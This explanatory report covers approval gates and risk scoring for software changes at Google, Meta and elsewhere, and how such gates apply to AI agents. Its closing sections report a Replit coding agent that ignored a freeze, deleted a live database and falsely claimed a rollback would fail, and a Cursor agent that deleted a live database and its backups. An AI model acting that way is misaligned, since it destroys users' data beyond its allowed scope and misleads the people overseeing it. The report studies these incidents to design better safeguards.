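Google has colleagues review code changes, configuration changes before release, and requests for access. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how the first two connect. Borg is the system that runs Google's programs.

1. At least one engineer other than the author approves the code. This is dual control applied to software.
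2. An isolated system builds the program and signs a certificate showing which source code it came from.
3. Before Borg starts the program, an automatic check compares it with the policy for that service.
4. If the program passes, Borg gives it the cryptographic credentials it needs to use other services and their data.

An engineer who has permission to launch programs still can't launch an unreviewed one on a protected service. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies. Changing a policy requires a code review, so nobody can weaken the gate alone.

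A company can use similar gates for changes to an agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends automated tests for minor changes to an agent's instructions and a colleague's review for new tool integrations. Giving the agent more autonomy or switching its model requires approval from a technical lead and a business owner. The lowest tier is for edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour, but that is hard to know before testing, so the company should move an edit to a higher tier if the tests show a change in behaviour.

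### Narrow tools and second approvers

Approving access to a server is much riskier than approving one action on it. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues give the example of sending a new settings file to a group of web servers. If the software that delivers the file logs in to each server, it can also shut the server down, replace its programs or read its data. Anyone who steals the software's credentials can do the same.

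Google's alternative is a small tool that can only receive a settings file, check it and restart the web server. Someone who stole access to the tool could still send a bad file, but could do nothing else with it. A separate program can limit how fast the file spreads, so that a fault in the delivery software doesn't reach every server at once.

Narrow tools also make approval more meaningful. Under multi-party authorization, a second person must approve a sensitive action or request for access. That person knows what will happen if they approve "send this file to these servers", but not if they approve an hour of full access.

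Barrett and colleagues describe two weaknesses of second approvers. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, so Google's book suggests letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or independently auditing a share of approvals. The approvers may also all use the same kind of computer, so an attacker who can take over one can probably take over several. For very risky operations, an organization can also require the requester to confirm on a specially secured phone. This doesn't protect against a dishonest employee, who would confirm their own request.

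### Emergency overrides

A strict gate can prolong an outage, especially if the gate itself is broken. Google therefore has an emergency override called breakglass. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the override regularly, monitoring every use, and restricting it to the team responsible for keeping services running.

An engineer who overrides Borg's release check has to give a reason. The system records the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Some teams review the past week's overrides at a meeting, where colleagues can spot access that the job didn't require. If people keep overriding the check for the same task, the company probably needs a safe tool for that task.

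Google also links sensitive actions to ticket numbers. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can check that the ticket belongs to that customer. An approval gate could require an agent to provide a ticket number too, because a program can verify one much more easily than a written explanation.

The agent shouldn't be able to use the override itself. An attacker could persuade it that there was an emergency, and a review the following week wouldn't bring back a deleted database.

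### Meta's risk scores

Meta scores each code change by how likely it is to cause a serious incident. The scoring grew out of code freezes, periods such as holidays when Meta held back changes because an outage would affect more users or fewer engineers were available to fix it. Meta initially held almost every change during these freezes. Later, experts listed the riskiest parts of the code, and the system held any change to them.

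Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, compared the experts' lists with two statistical models on past changes. Each method held 27.3% of changes:

| Method | Share of serious incidents caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Experts' lists | 38% |
| Model that scores files | 56% |
| Model that scores the whole change | 61% |

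The experts did only moderately better than chance. They marked whole folders, so the system held harmless edits to comments along with dangerous changes. The strongest predictor in both models was whether a file had been part of an earlier incident.

The model also gave higher risk scores to changes with more reviewers, probably because engineers ask more colleagues to check changes they already consider dangerous. Removing reviewers would lower the score but probably make the change more dangerous. Meta therefore prefers predictors that suggest a useful remedy.

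### How Meta trained the model

The next version uses a language model. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the training:

1. They collected 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused a serious incident. Meta's engineers investigate the cause of every incident, so these labels are unusually reliable.
2. They rebalanced the examples to five harmless changes for every harmful one. Otherwise, a model could be right 99.8% of the time by calling everything harmless.
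3. They showed the model each change's title, test commands and edited lines, and trained it to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
4. For a new change, the risk score is the probability that the model gives to the answer 1.

The best model had also learned from Meta's earlier code changes before this training. The researchers tested it on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which caused incidents.

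| Riskiest changes held | Incidents caught by the earlier statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model did almost as well in another part of Meta whose changes it hadn't trained on, catching 39.4% of incidents at the 10% threshold. "Caught" means the gate would have held the change, though the fault might still have gone unnoticed.

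### One threshold worked through

At the 10% threshold, the gate would hold 18,105 of the 181,052 changes. About 129 of these would be harmful, or one in 140. The other 176 harmful changes would go ahead, a miss rate of 58%. The false-block rate would be about 10%.

Those are poor results for a gate that refuses actions, but the score is useful for deciding where to direct reviewers' time. A held change is almost seven times as likely to be harmful as one the gate lets through. Dividing the test results into bands shows how quickly the benefit of another review falls. The last column assumes that an extra review costs $50 and catches half of the harmful changes.

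| Changes, riskiest first | Number | Harmful | Harmful share | Loss per incident at which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 1 in 113 | $11,300 |
| Next 5% | 9,052 | 49 | 1 in 185 | $18,500 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 1 in 514 | $51,400 |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | 1 in 2,586 | $259,000 |

If an incident usually costs $30,000, the company should review the riskiest 10% of changes, and perhaps slightly more. If an incident during a holiday sale would cost $100,000, reviewing half of all changes is worth the expense. Abreu and colleagues describe a similar pattern at Meta, which holds 5% of changes at weekends and 50% around Black Friday.

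Meta's score is the closest working example of a gate based on estimated consequences, but it estimates only how likely a change is to cause an incident. A ten-minute login outage and the exposure of private messages could both count as serious incidents. Meta accounts for the size of the harm mainly by changing the threshold when an outage would be worse. A gate for agents would need a separate estimate of the damage.

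Few companies have the thousands of investigated incidents needed to train such a model themselves, but the method may still suit other large services. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon's Prime Video, which has to manage code changes during live events.

### Results in use

Meta first tested scoring on a large scale over three days in July 2023, using the model that scores files. The gate held 26% of changes. Developers released about a third of those by choosing a pre-approved reason. They escalated another 1% of all changes for approval, and approvers let through 0.28% of all changes, fewer than three in ten of those escalated. By comparison, Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 figure. Meta had no serious incidents during the three days, despite record traffic.

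Over the following winter holidays, Meta scored whole changes and held 16% of them. 42% more changes went live than in the previous winter and incidents fell by 52%, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds. However, Mockus and colleagues compared two different years, so better testing or easier projects could also have reduced incidents.

By 2025, the language-model version, called Diff Risk Score, had allowed Meta to end its major code freezes. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with "minimal production impact", but gives no incident count. Diff Risk Score also highlights the risky lines in a change. Meta had found 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and reviewers, and was building models for changes to settings, another large source of incidents.

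### A randomised trial on the riskiest changes

Meta has also tested a stronger gate in a randomized trial. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. About half went through the usual review. The other half got an additional reviewer, and a warning appeared if the author tried to release the change without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

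| Outcome | Difference with the stronger gate |
|---|---|
| Authors abandoned the change | +13% |
| Final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6% |
| Time reviewers spent on the change | +1% |
| Time from publishing the change to closing it | +0.5% |

Because Meta assigned changes at random, the gate almost certainly caused these differences. But the trial didn't measure incidents. Code authors may have made their changes safer, or they may have just found ways to lower the score. For example, changing more files raised the score in Meta's earlier model, so splitting a large change into several small ones could lower each score without reducing the total risk. Paraspatki and colleagues don't report how often code authors did this.

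In a second trial, a new program chose reviewers with more relevant experience with the code and its author. Reviewers spent 11% more time on each change, and the recommended reviewers made 10% more comments. There was no measurable difference in the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold.

### Changes that nobody reviews

Meta now uses the same score to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers were falling behind. Each developer produced 51% more changes than a year earlier, and AI agents were responsible for over 80% of the increase.

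The system, called RADAR, has different rules for different sources of changes:

| Source | Requirement for skipping human review |
|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same kind of edit each time | Engineers have approved the program |
| An AI agent following a trusted set of instructions | The change scores among the safest 50%, and an AI reviewer accepts it |
| An AI agent without that trusted status | The change scores among the safest 20%, and an AI reviewer accepts it |
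| A person | The change scores among the safest 5%, an AI reviewer accepts it, and it passes stricter final checks |

To qualify, a set of agent instructions typically needs 60 days without an incident and few reversed changes, though each part of Meta can choose its own settings. RADAR also limits how many changes each set can release in a day, and people can still reject an agent's change during a delay before release.

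Meta's rule requires a record for the specific task, so it is more demanding than AWS's graduated design, which can promote an agent after 50 good actions of any kind. Under Meta's rule, two months of safely deleting unused code doesn't earn an agent permission to change the login system.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them one-third as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so one would expect a large gap even if its review had no effect. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safer half of changes had about one-eighth as many incidents as the riskier half. RADAR's other filters, such as excluding sensitive code, would widen the gap.

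Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. The record shows that Meta can release hundreds of thousands of selected changes without human review and have few incidents. To find out whether human review would have prevented any of those incidents, Meta could send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers.

### Surveys of approval boards

Some companies require approval from someone outside the team that wrote the change, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that meets to approve releases). DORA, a Google research programme, has studied this practice through large surveys of people who work in software.

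DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that external approval slows delivery and that no evidence links formal external review to fewer failed changes. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a similar result from the 2014–2017 surveys. Companies with external approval released changes less often and took longer to recover from failures than companies without it, but about the same share of their changes failed.

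The surveys rely on what people say about their own companies. Someone frustrated by a slow board may judge its effects more harshly, and few people know their company's exact failure rate. The surveys also compare different companies, which may have had different failure rates before anyone set up a board.

A useful board could therefore appear to have no effect. Suppose 20% of changes fail at companies with unreliable software, and these companies set up boards that cut the rate to 15%. If more reliable companies have a 15% failure rate without a board, a survey will find no difference between the groups, even though the boards prevented a quarter of the failures at the companies that use them.

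This is a realistic possibility, since DORA says that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. DORA argues that the added approvals make the problems worse, because slow approval leads teams to combine many changes into one large release, which is riskier and harder to repair. It reports that its data support this explanation, but the data are correlational. A study that followed the same companies before and after they introduced an approval board would be more convincing.

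The FCA, the UK financial regulator, examined over a million technology changes made by financial firms in 2019. Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), boards approved more than 90% of the major changes, and some boards rejected none. Because most major changes caused no incident, even a board that made no mistakes would have approved the great majority. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes.

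The type of approval may explain why these findings differ. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found a strong link between availability and effective change management in general, but no link between better availability and sending every change to a board. DORA favours keeping approval, with review by a colleague who knows the code, automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. The surveys are evidence against sending every change to a distant committee, but they don't test a graduated gate.

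### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to stop making changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

The only gate on the Replit agent was Lemkin's instruction, which the agent could ignore. During a freeze at Meta, by contrast, the release software blocks a change whatever its author intends. The Replit agent's credentials also let it alter the live database, although it was still helping to develop the app.

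Almost any graduated gate would have classed deleting a database as high-risk. Microsoft's sample policy would have blocked the action automatically. A gate that asked Lemkin for approval would have depended on him reading the request, though he had good reason to be alert during a freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on the development copy then can't delete the live data, even if nobody is watching.

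### PocketOS: the wrong environment

The second incident is harder for an approval gate to handle. Car-rental businesses rely on a system from a company called PocketOS. In 2026, a coding agent in Cursor was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the rental businesses.

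Ji and colleagues attribute the incident to an unenforced limit that was meant to keep the task in the staging environment. The agent deleted both the live database and the backups, so its credentials must have given it access to both, whatever its instructions said.

Whether a graduated gate would have classified the deletion as high-risk depends on what it could look up. Judged by the task alone, deleting test data would have looked routine. The command might contain only the storage's ID, so the gate would have to check which environment that ID belonged to. Auto mode's classifier could have the same problem, because it doesn't receive the tool outputs that might identify the storage.

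A fixed rule requiring approval for every database deletion would have stopped the command even without this information. The approver would still have needed to see in the request that the database was live and that its backups would be deleted too. A scheme that treats a deletion as reversible whenever backups exist would have rated the risk far too low, because the agent could also delete the backups.

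The agents in both incidents probably acted directly on the databases. If so, code review and release gates wouldn't have helped, and Meta's risk score would have missed the deletions because it rates code changes, not commands. The most reliable protection for PocketOS would have been a credential that worked only in staging, with the backups under a separate account that the agent couldn't use.
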